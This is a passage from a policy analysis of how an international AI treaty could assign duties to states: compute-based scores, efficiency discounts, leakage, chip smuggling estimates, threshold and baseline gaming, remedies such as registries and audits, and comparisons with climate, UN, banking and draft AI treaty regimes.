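| Not counted | 1 | 80% | 4% | 60% | 16% |
| Threefold | 1/3 | 93% | 0.4% | 87% | 1.8% |
| Sixtyfold | 1/60 | 99.7% | 0.001% | 99.3% | 0.004% |

Even the lowest estimate of the discount rate gives past conduct almost no weight. Negotiators who accepted this kind of discount could count only the latest year and avoid arguing about the rate.

They should hesitate to accept this discount, though, because efficiency measures how far an old model has fallen behind, not how much harm it can still do. For released weights, r should perhaps stay close to 1 until defences catch up. Oddly, the discount also gives no weight to the research that produces better methods, even though that research is why old training takes less compute to repeat.

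#### A pioneer and a fast follower

Suppose that State C has no AI developers now but once had the world's leading laboratory. That laboratory published the methods everyone uses and did all the training until it closed two years ago. State A did 18 units of training last year and 70 this year, while State B did 2 and then 30. Total training therefore grew fivefold in every row except the third, where last year's total is 40 units, split between A and B in the same 9:1 ratio.

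| What counts | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest year only | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| All years | 70.4% | 25.6% | 4% |
| All years, 2.5-fold growth | 63.6% | 20.4% | 16% |
| All years, threefold efficiency discount | 70.9% | 28.6% | 0.4% |
| All years, sixtyfold efficiency discount | 70.1% | 29.9% | Almost 0% |

C's score is tiny under most of these rules, even though A and B might not have frontier models without its research. Canada is in a similar position. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition model whose results led much of the field to adopt large neural networks. Training took about a week on two consumer graphics cards and used roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a billionth of the estimate for Grok 4.

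A treaty could score published research separately, but that would probably be unwise. The Toronto researchers could hardly have foreseen today's models, so Caney's limit would cap Canada's debt at what it gained from their work. That gain may have been small, because Google bought the researchers' company the following year. Adding to a state's duties for influential papers would also discourage universities from publishing useful work.

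Counting all years lowers the share of B, the fast follower, only slightly, from 30 to 25.6 per cent, and this advantage would nearly disappear within another year or two. B also started with methods that C had developed and published, so its low past compute is a poor measure of how much it owes to earlier work.

Because new training runs are larger than old ones, a treaty could score only a state's training from the latest year and lose very little accuracy. Released weights need separate treatment, because larger new runs do not make them less dangerous. The home state of a developer that released a dangerous model could owe a duty, such as helping other countries defend against its misuse, for as long as the model adds to the risk.

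### Which states would prefer which basis

Sinden writes that in climate talks, developed countries argue in terms of efficiency and developing countries in terms of justice. The same split is unlikely for AI, because most rich countries have no frontier developers, while China, which climate treaties class as a developing country, has some.

The United Nations' regular budget gives a rough idea of how costs would be divided by ability to pay. The United States pays 22 per cent of it, the maximum for any member, and China pays about 20 per cent. The United States has received 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022, and China about 10 per cent. On a bill of $1 billion, the United States would owe $220 million under the UN scale and $720 million if costs were divided by computing power received. China would owe about $200 million under the UN scale and about $100 million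 by computing power.

On these figures, the United States should prefer ability to pay and China should prefer contribution, if the treaty measures contribution by chips on each country's territory. China would find contribution much less attractive if the treaty counted open-weight downloads instead. Japan and Germany are rich but train few frontier models, so they should also prefer contribution. Poor countries without AI developers would owe little on either basis. They have more to fear from a beneficiary rule that charged for use, or from unfunded duties to inspect data centres.

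The United States would pay about $60 million less of the same $1 billion bill if the calculation counted every year since 2022 instead of only the latest period, because its share of new computing power has risen to 78 per cent. In climate talks, by contrast, counting past emissions was against its interest.

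## Leakage and manipulation of national scores

Once a high score costs money, governments and companies have a reason to lower it without reducing the danger. They can move activity abroad, hide it, reshape it to fall under a threshold, or inflate the baseline from which the treaty measures their progress.

| Failure | Measures it spoils most | Measures that hold up better |
|---|---|---|
| Moving activity abroad | Compute or chips counted by host | Compute counted by user, models counted by developer |
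| Hiding it | Chip stocks, declared training compute, incident counts | Open-weight releases, which are public |
| Staying under a threshold | Counts of training runs or models above a cut-off | Total compute |
| Inflating a baseline | Any required cut from a past level | Scores for current activity |

### Moving activity abroad

If State A's firms in the four-state example move another 10 units of training to State C, A's host score falls from 50 to 40 and C's rises from 30 to 40. The world still does 100 units of training, so the global risk stays the same. If the states split a $1 billion bill by host score, A saves $100 million and C pays it instead.

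Economists call this leakage and express it as a rate:

leakage rate = rise in activity abroad ÷ fall in activity at home

The rate here is 10 ÷ 10, or 100 per cent. A's user score stays at 70, so counting by user prevents this kind of leakage unless the developer changes nationality, as Manus did.

Leakage can also happen when nobody moves anything. Suppose A's firms really do cut their training by 10 units and buy fewer chips. State D's chipmaker still has those chips to sell, and if it lowers the price a little, other countries' developers will buy more. The result depends on how buyers and the chipmaker respond to the lower price:

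leakage rate = extra units others buy ÷ (extra units others buy + units D stops making)

If others buy three more units for every unit that D stops making, the leakage rate is 75 per cent, and 7.5 of the 10 units A gave up are used elsewhere. If D's output is fixed, all 10 are. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI chips, but Epoch AI reports that demand for them still exceeds supply, so the rate could be high in the short run. Counting by user does not help here, because A's own use has fallen.

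Global risk can rise if the work moves to a state with weaker oversight. In the high-risk case, a unit of State B's compute is about 1.7 times as dangerous as a unit of State A's. If B's developers take over all 10 units that A gives up, the global probability of catastrophe rises from 70 to 72 per cent, although total compute has not changed and A's score has improved.

### Carbon leakage and the EU border levy

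Climate economists have studied leakage for decades because a carbon price in one country may drive factories to another. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade permits. Estimates of the leakage rate from economic models averaged 27 per cent and ranged from −8 to 90 per cent. The rate is negative if cleaner technology spreads abroad. But studies of actual international trade under these schemes found almost no leakage on average, perhaps because the European Union gave vulnerable industries most of their permits for free.

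Other estimates fall between these two. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, an OECD working paper, calculates that leakage through trade offset around 13 per cent of the cuts that carbon prices produced at cement and steel plants. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* finds a median of about 3 per cent across manufacturing sectors in 49 countries, but an average of 14 per cent, because some sectors and small open economies leak much more. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) models a Danish carbon tax and finds leakage of about 70 per cent, which it attributes to EU climate policies. Under the EU's cap, for example, a firm elsewhere can use a permit that a Danish firm no longer needs, much as another developer can buy the chips that A gives up.

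The low figures for trade are weak evidence that leakage would be low for AI. Chen and colleagues found clear evidence that firms put new investment outside the regulated area, even in Chinese pilot schemes with an average carbon price of only $5 a tonne. Steelworks last for decades, so new investment changes a country's share of steelmaking slowly. But world AI compute grows so fast that about 70 per cent of what will exist a year from now is not yet installed. If developers chose different countries for their new data centres, host scores could change greatly within a year.

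Leakage falls as more countries join. In the models, covering another 10 per cent of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by about 5 percentage points. One study in the review estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the EU's efforts.

The EU's other answer is a border levy. Since 1 January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge on the emissions from making them. The rate follows the price of EU emission permits, which S&P Global put at about €78 a tonne for the first quarter. The charge starts small, because EU producers still get most of their permits free and importers get a matching reduction. ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets, reports that the EU is cutting the free permits by 2.5 per cent a year in 2026 and 2027.

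In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, such levies lower leakage by about 8 percentage points but do not eliminate it. They also create new ways to cheat. A European Commission proposal in the Council of the EU's files discusses importers who misclassify or under-declare goods. According to *EU CBAM*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, the Commission also wants to extend the levy in 2028 to products made largely of steel or aluminium. Otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the levy on steel by shipping finished machines.

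An AI treaty could similarly charge companies in member states for using models trained outside the treaty. Customs officers can weigh imported steel, but a treaty body would have to rely on the foreign developer's report of how much compute went into a model, or assume a high figure until the developer proved otherwise.

### Hiding chips

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, and the top of the range would be more than half.

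- **Chips leaving legal channels.** The analysts listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for claims that might be false and for chips that might not have reached China, then raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median was 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
- **Chips on sale in China.** They multiplied the likely number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. After an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers, the median was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

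The detection rate is the weakest input. The analysts assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, and chose a median of 25 per cent partly because of research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 240,000 of the alleged chips reached China, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 300,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2.4 million.

Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the total in the list of allegations. One involves the American server maker Super Micro, some of whose staff face criminal charges, and the other involves Megaspeed, the cloud company in the Johor case. Courts have not tested most of these claims.

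ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million, is fairly close to Epoch AI's. But ChinaTalk's estimate and part of Epoch AI's calculation both used a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

#### Comparing both sides of a trade record

When goods cross a border legally, both the exporting and importing countries record them. A smuggler may need to deceive only one of them. For example, Malaysia requires a permit to export advanced American AI chips, so a smuggler there has a reason to hide them. An importer in China has less reason to lie, because selling the chips there is legal.

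An analyst can look for smuggling by comparing two countries' records of the same trade. China's and Malaysia's records of their server trade in 2024–25 differ about sixfold, a gap of $3.2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case held about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. This assumes that all the missing servers contained AI chips.

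A false declaration can produce this kind of gap. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers, worth about $12 million, that a syndicate had declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

Gaps can also have innocent causes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Customs-BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem* compares American and Chinese records of China's exports to the United States. The two totals for 2018 to 2024 differed by only 1.3 per cent, but the gap changed sharply around 2020. Tariffs, pandemic shipping, relocated factories and measurement drift could all explain the change, and trade records alone cannot show which did. A sixfold difference is much harder to explain this way, but a treaty body should still treat it as a reason to investigate,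 not as proof.

The method cannot detect smuggling if the smuggler lies to both customs services in the same way. Customs categories are also too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, an unofficial data site. The method also misses chips rented abroad, because renting leaves no import record.

### Staying under a threshold

Suppose a treaty counts only training runs of at least 10 units of compute, and A's firms do seven runs of 10, so A's score is 70. If the firms stop each run halfway, save the model and later start a "new" run of 5 units from the saved copy, A's score falls to zero, even though the firms use the same compute and end up with the same models.

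A limit on a single run works best when nearly all of a model's ability comes from one long period of training. It loses force as more of the ability comes from elsewhere:

- **Later training.** Developers continue to train a finished model on new tasks, for example by letting it attempt problems and rewarding success. Each round may be small, but the improvements accumulate.
- **Distillation.** When a developer distils a stronger model, the new model's training run leaves out the compute that went into the original.
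- **Computing at the time of use.** A model often does better if it can work longer on a problem, or make many attempts and keep the best. This needs no training, so a training limit misses it.

Adding up all the training behind a model would stop developers from splitting runs. The total could also cover distillation if it included the stronger model's training, although a developer that had copied a rival's model would not know how much training the rival had used. Computing done when a model is used would need a separate measure, such as the capacity of the data centres that serve the model.

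Thresholds can also shift activity to firms that nobody supervises. Chen and colleagues cite two studies in which emissions schemes that covered only firms above a certain size pushed resources towards smaller, dirtier firms. A compute threshold could have a similar effect if it led investors to favour many small laboratories with few safety staff.

### Inflating a baseline

Some treaties require a cut from a past level instead of scoring current activity. Suppose B normally does 30 units of training and expects a treaty to demand a 20 per cent cut from next year's level. B could raise its training to 60 units next year and then cut it to 48. It would comply and still do 60 per cent more training than it normally does.

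A baseline can be too generous even if nobody manipulates it. The Kyoto Protocol allowed Russia and Ukraine to emit at their 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012, although their industries had shrunk drastically after the Soviet Union collapsed. By the end of 2012 the countries with Kyoto targets had about 13 billion tonnes of surplus allowances, equal to roughly a quarter of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions. Russia, Ukraine and eastern Europe held most of the surplus. A country that bought these allowances could use them to meet its own target without anyone cutting emissions.

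Because AI activity is growing, a later baseline year gives a state a higher ceiling. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a state that persuades the others to set the baseline one year later gets a ceiling five times as high. Delaying the talks to get a later baseline would be easier than falsifying records.

Paying for reductions can further increase the incentive to inflate a baseline. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide. Under Kyoto's clean development mechanism, factories in developing countries earned credits for destroying it. The campaign group EIA (2010) put the cost of destroying it as low as $0.20 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while a credit for one tonne sold for about $16. These projects received credits worth more than $2 billion between 2003 and 2008.

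A factory could profit from making more waste just to destroy it, because the margin was as high as 80 to 1. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. The crediting rules also seemed to determine how much refrigerant they made. The EU later banned the credits from its carbon market. The overall damage is less certain. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, a study by Resources for the Future, a US think tank, found that regulators gave some plants too few credits, which nearly offset the excess given to others.

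If an AI treaty paid states to cancel training runs or scrap chips, a government could announce an enormous training run that it never meant to carry out and then collect money for cancelling it. A government could also exaggerate its safety claims to earn a discount for risk reductions that never happened.

### Remedies and their costs

| Failure | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moving activity abroad | Count by both host and user | Operators must reveal their customers |
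| Hiding it | Chip registry and random audits | Inspectors see commercial and military secrets |
| Staying under a threshold | Adjustable thresholds that cover all of a model's training | Less certainty for developers, and repeated disputes |
| Inflating a baseline | A reference date before the talks began | Real changes since that date do not count |
| Any of these | Several indicators at once | More data to collect, and arguments over weights |

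One way to count by both host and user is to average the two scores. When A's firms move 10 units to C, A's average falls from 60 to 55, half the reduction it would get under a host rule. Giving each state the higher of its two scores would keep A at 70 but raise C from 30 to 40, so the world total would rise from 130 to 140 with no increase in training.

A recent case suggests that a chip registry could help trace restricted chips to their original buyer. In November 2026 a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. A local company had pledged it as security for a $14 million loan, and the public filing listed its serial numbers, according to NewsBricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, traced those numbers to a customer in Malaysia. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China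 Came Through Malaysia* (2026), that customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations.

Checking the manufacturer's records worked, but only after a borrower had published the numbers. A registry would make such checks routine. Setting one up would require an inventory of the millions of chips already in use, and chipmakers would have to disclose their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has already asked Nvidia for this information.

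Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 per cent of the racks on a site's register are missing, a random check of 300 entries has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors would also have to make the chips run a test calculation, because the accused in the Super Micro case allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing by the think tank BISI. Checks of registered sites cannot find secret ones, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as power use or satellite images, to decide where else to look.

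Because inspectors will miss some cheating, penalties must be larger than the gains from it. If hiding chips saves a state $100 million and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the penalty must exceed $400 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Few governments would agree in advance to pay that much based on the findings of foreign inspectors.

Sastry and colleagues recommend periodically revisiting controls on computing technology. A technical committee could adjust a threshold faster than a conference of governments, but this would change states' scores, and so their duties, without their consent. As a compromise, the parties could let the committee move the threshold only within limits they had set.

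Using several indicators makes manipulation harder because a state has to falsify all of them consistently. If state B declares little compute but its firms release models as good as state A's, the firms may have better methods, may have distilled A's models or may be hiding chips. Inspectors could not tell which from the mismatch alone, but they would have a reason to question those firms. The indicators should not all come from the same source, because a chip registry and an import count that both rely on the manufacturer's sales records would miss any sale left out of those records.

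### States that overstate their activity

Governments sometimes want to look more powerful than they are. In the late 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when the country had only a handful that could reach the United States. A state might exaggerate its AI activity to attract investors, deter a rival, or join talks limited to leading powers. Companies have their own reasons to exaggerate, and a treaty body could mistake their publicity, such as Alibaba's download claims, for evidence.

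A state that overstated its score would distort every state's share, because the others' percentages would fall. The overstatement could also increase the danger by making a race look closer than it is.

Comparing trade records helps here too. If a state claims to have imported a million chips but its suppliers recorded sales of only 200,000, the claim is probably false. The Council on Foreign Relations article uses this comparison to test the suspicion that Chinese companies inflate their exports to collect tax refunds, and finds no matching inflation in the partner countries' import data.

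A treaty could also discourage states from misreporting their compute by using one declared figure to set both voting weight and payments. International Monetary Fund quotas work in a similar way, largely determining both how much a member pays in and how many votes it has. Under such a treaty, a state that exaggerated its compute would have to pay more, while one that hid compute would lose votes. However, a state that cared much more about money than influence would still understate its compute.

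## From a score to treaty duties

Once each state has a score, the parties must still decide how the duties of a state that scores 30 should differ from those of a state that scores 10. They can assign duties in proportion to scores, by bands of scores or by a single threshold. The choice should depend on how much damage a wrong score would do.

Proportional shares suit money:

payment = total bill × state's score ÷ sum of all scores

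Any error in a score then changes what each state pays. If inspectors overstate State B's 30 units by a tenth, B pays 32 per cent of the bill (33 ÷ 103) instead of 30, and State A saves the difference. A therefore has a reason to defend any mistake that counts against B. A fixed fee per unit would avoid this, but nobody would know in advance how much the treaty would collect. Overpayments are at least easy to refund once somebody finds the error.

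Bands suit inspection and reporting duties. A treaty might require a yearly report from states with scores below 10, add a yearly inspection for those from 10 to 40, and station permanent inspectors in states above 40. B stays in the middle band whether its score is 20, 30 or 33, so a rough score is good enough unless a state is near the boundary between two bands. Suppose measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of measured scores fall within 5 points of the true score. A state with a true score of 50 would be put in the wrong band about 2 per cent of the time, and a state with a true score of 42 about a third of the time.

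Limits on training are harder to grade, because a developer is either allowed to start a training run or not. If the treaty limited only states with scores above 25, it would bind B under the user rule, which gives B 30, but not under the host rule, which gives B 20. A state at 26 would have to stop its largest runs while a state at 24 carried on, so the first would probably move two units abroad. A refund could not correct a mistake, because a state that the treaty wrongly restricts may lose its position, and one that it wrongly leaves free may train the model that causes a catastrophe. The threshold should therefore apply to each training run, wherever it takes place, rather than to a state's total.

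Drafters can make the other thresholds less abrupt. They can charge only for the part of a score above the threshold, as income tax does, so that a state one unit over pays for only that unit. They can also move a state into the top band when its score reaches 40 but keep it there until the score falls to 35, so that small errors do not move it in and out every year.

### Five scores for the same four states

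The table shows each invented state's share of a common $100 million fund. The first three rows base the shares on training compute. The two Shapley rows use the high-risk case, with standalone probabilities of 50 per cent for State A and 40 per cent for State B. The last row adds State D as an indispensable chip supplier.

| Payment in $ million | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
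| Host | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| User | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultimate owner | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, two developer states | 57.1 | 42.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, developers and chip supplier | 26.2 | 19.0 | 0 | 54.8 |

A owes more than B in every row, but the other rankings change. C owes more than B under the host rule and nothing under the others. D owes nothing in four rows and more than A and B combined in the fifth. (The Shapley rows leave out hosts. If they included hosts, and C's data centres were as hard to replace as D's chips, C would owe as much as D.) The gap between A and B also varies, since A owes four times as much as B under the ownership rule but only 1.3 times as much in the first Shapley row. A count of released models put B ahead of A.

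Grouping the scores into bands removes some of this variation. Under all three compute rules, A gets permanent inspectors and B gets a yearly inspection, although A's bill ranges from $50 million to $80 million. But B moves into the top band in the first Shapley row, and A drops out of it in the second.

The two developer states, A and B, each have the lightest duties when the treaty counts the chip supplier, D. If A and B wrote the treaty together, they would share an interest in a theory of responsibility that assigns most of the duties to D.

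### How other regimes turn numbers into duties

The Montreal Protocol used a limit of 0.3 kilograms of consumption per person to decide which developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and the same limit affects who pays. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Countries that do not qualify for the extra time finance a fund that covers the others' costs, and they divide the bill by the United Nations scale of assessments. For a developing country with 10 million people, the limit is 3,000 tonnes, so it could receive money if it consumed 2,900 tonnes but had to contribute if it consumed 3,100.

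A similar limit on AI compute per person would have odd results. Small states with many data centres, such as Singapore, would probably cross it long before China did.

The United Nations scale starts from each country's share of world income, averaged over several years, with an allowance for foreign debt. Countries with below-average income per head then get a discount:

discount = 0.8 × (1 − income per head ÷ world average)

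A country at half the world average gets a 40 per cent discount, and richer members make up the difference. Each member pays at least 0.001 per cent of the budget and at most 22 per cent. The maximum was 25 per cent until 2000, when the United States persuaded the others to lower it.

This kind of cap works at the UN because about 190 other members share the excess, but it would work badly for a treaty with two main payers. If the four states capped A's payment at $50 million under the user rule, B would have to pay the other $50 million instead of $30 million.

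Bank regulators use bands of scores to set capital requirements. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores the largest banks on their size, links to other banks, complexity, business abroad and how hard they would be to replace. In each category, a bank's score is its share of the total for all the banks in the sample. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, in hundredths of a per cent. A bank that scores between 130 and 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. This surcharge rises to 1.5 per cent for scores between 230 and 329, and to 3.5 per cent in the top band.

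For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a rise in score from 229 to 230 increases the capital it must hold by $5 billion. Economists have found that some banks shrink at the end of the year, when regulators take the figures, and grow again afterwards. In 2024 the committee proposed using averages over the whole year instead. An AI treaty that counted chips on a single date would give states a similar incentive to lower their count temporarily.

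The Greenhouse Development Rights framework, which researchers and campaigners published in 2007 and revised in 2008, comes closest to turning CBDR into a formula:

index = ½ × share of responsibility + ½ × share of capacity

Responsibility is cumulative emissions since 1990, and capacity is income. Both exclude each person's first $7,500 of yearly income and the associated emissions, so people below that threshold add nothing to their country's index, while rich people add to it even in poor countries. For 2010, the United States had 36.4 per cent of the world's responsibility and 29.7 per cent of its capacity, which gave it an index of 33.1 per cent. China had about a fifth of the world's people and an index of 5.5 per cent. No climate treaty has adopted the formula.

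Suppose A has 50 per cent of the four states' combined capacity, B has 25, C has 5 and D has 20. If responsibility follows the user rule, A pays $60 million, B $27.5 million, C $2.5 million and D $10 million. D now pays something because it is rich, and negotiators do not have to settle how much of the danger comes from its chips. They would still argue about the weights, since giving responsibility a weight of only a quarter would lower A's payment to $55 million and raise D's to $15 million.

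### How draft AI treaties choose who owes what

The main AI proposals identify the leading states by their current capability and use compute to decide which activities to restrict. They do not measure how much each state contributes to global AI risk.

The most complete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require every party to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would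 have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

These limits are the same for every country because Scher and colleagues expect them to fail if any country is left out. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They would rather limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead.

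The draft gives states unequal power and financial duties. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues choose these two because they lead the field and no deal would be viable without them. States with "specific leverage over AI development", which could include the Netherlands or Japan, might join the council later. Only council members would fund the regular budget, on a scale they set themselves.

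The draft has no formula for dividing the budget. The United States would pay about $88 million of a $100 million budget if the two governments split it in proportion to the AI computing power supplied to each since 2022, but about $52 million if they used the ratio of their United Nations contributions.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" with fewer outright bans. Training above a compute threshold would require audits of the model, its security and the developer's governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. States would have unequal duties without being scored, because each would supervise one set of audits for every large training run its developers do.

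The difficulty is where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found that thresholds in earlier proposals ranged ten-thousandfold, from 10²¹ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) to 10²⁵ FLOP in a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI. Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that falls below the European Union's threshold, would also fall below PauseAI's but exceed the other three that Scholefield and colleagues list. Some drafts set more than one threshold. Tolga Bilge's would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

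Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, is a scenario, not a treaty text. The project's *AI 2040* calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, describes the terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and audit each other's data centres. They would also share a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it at the same time and rate.

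Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan as recommending a deal between "all major world powers". But in Alexander's summary, the other countries are close to observers. They follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He adds that including them is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

An equal ceiling would require the United States to give up its lead, and Alexander notes that an enforced tie would favour China because it is behind. The plan does not use contribution to risk to justify this difference. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, also objects that the plan explains how governments would monitor compute but has no decision procedures. The plan would need these because the ceiling moves every year and somebody has to decide how far.

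### Duties without a score

The simplest alternative is to name the states that owe more. The American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took this approach, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes. Eighteen countries kept almost unrestricted access, China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced an effective ban, and all others got conditional, capped access. A list is quick to write and needs no inspectors, but a state that dislikes its place can only lobby to change it. Poland, a NATO ally, protested its place in the middle tier.

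Governments could also set their own pledges, as they do under the Paris Agreement. This is the easiest kind of treaty to sign, because no government has to accept a number from anyone else. It is also the easiest to satisfy without doing anything new, because governments can pledge what they already planned to do. Weak pledges of money or safety research would leave the treaty short of funds, while a single weak pledge to limit training could undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

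Uniform limits avoid that problem and seem right for the most dangerous activities. But they do not settle who pays for the inspectors or what a state should get in return for giving up a lead.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each state's rules for frontier AI, and that states without a certificate be barred from importing advanced chips. This would give importers a strong reason to regulate, without anyone having to calculate each state's share of the risk. The threat of losing imports would work less well against a country that designs or makes its own chips.

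A treaty can also charge companies directly. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for damage from tanker spills, charge each company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year, in proportion to its tonnage. Governments report the names and quantities but generally do not pay. An AI fund could similarly charge every developer whose training compute exceeds a set amount. The parties would still need an indicator, but they could avoid most arguments over whether Google DeepMind is British or American, since the company would owe the same either way.

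This would not replace the duties of states. Some governments have failed to file their oil reports for years, and an AI developer could escape the charge if its government stayed outside the treaty. Companies also cannot admit foreign inspectors to a country or license its exports.

### Whether a score would keep the United States and China out

A treaty without the United States and China would miss nearly all frontier training, so a score that led them to stay out would defeat its own purpose. One reason to expect this is that Trump already opposes "globalist" regulation, and a score based on located chips would assign most of the risk to his country. Governments also rejected Brazil's formula once they could see what it would require of them. A published score would also give critics at home and abroad an official number to quote, even if the treaty stated that the score created no liability.

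But the evidence for this is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite. The United States has long paid its UN dues under a public formula, after negotiating a lower cap on the share any one state pays. Researchers already publish each country's share of chips and notable models, and the two governments are still talking. The payments would be small, since the whole $100 million fund equals about two weeks' revenue from one new 100-megawatt data centre.

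An expensive duty, such as a heavy charge, would reduce what a country gains from cooperating, so it could end cooperation early. In Gan's model, two rivals keep to a pause voluntarily only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. With illustrative numbers, cooperation is possible until month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A modest charge that paid for cheaper monitoring might therefore prolong cooperation.

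A score would probably not be the main obstacle to a treaty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds or who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, and he thinks these concessions are the most likely to make Washington refuse. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment, and removing the score would not solve either problem.

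The claim that a score would deter the two countries is therefore fairly convincing if the score decides who must slow down, but much weaker if it only divides the cost of inspections. In the second case, the two governments could simply bargain over the split, as the MIRI draft expects. The measure would be more useful for deciding when a third state should join them. A treaty could name the United States and China now and add any state whose developers later exceed, say, 10 per cent of the world's training compute. It could also require the underlying figures to be kept confidential and only each state's band to be published, so rivals would learn less about how close the race was.
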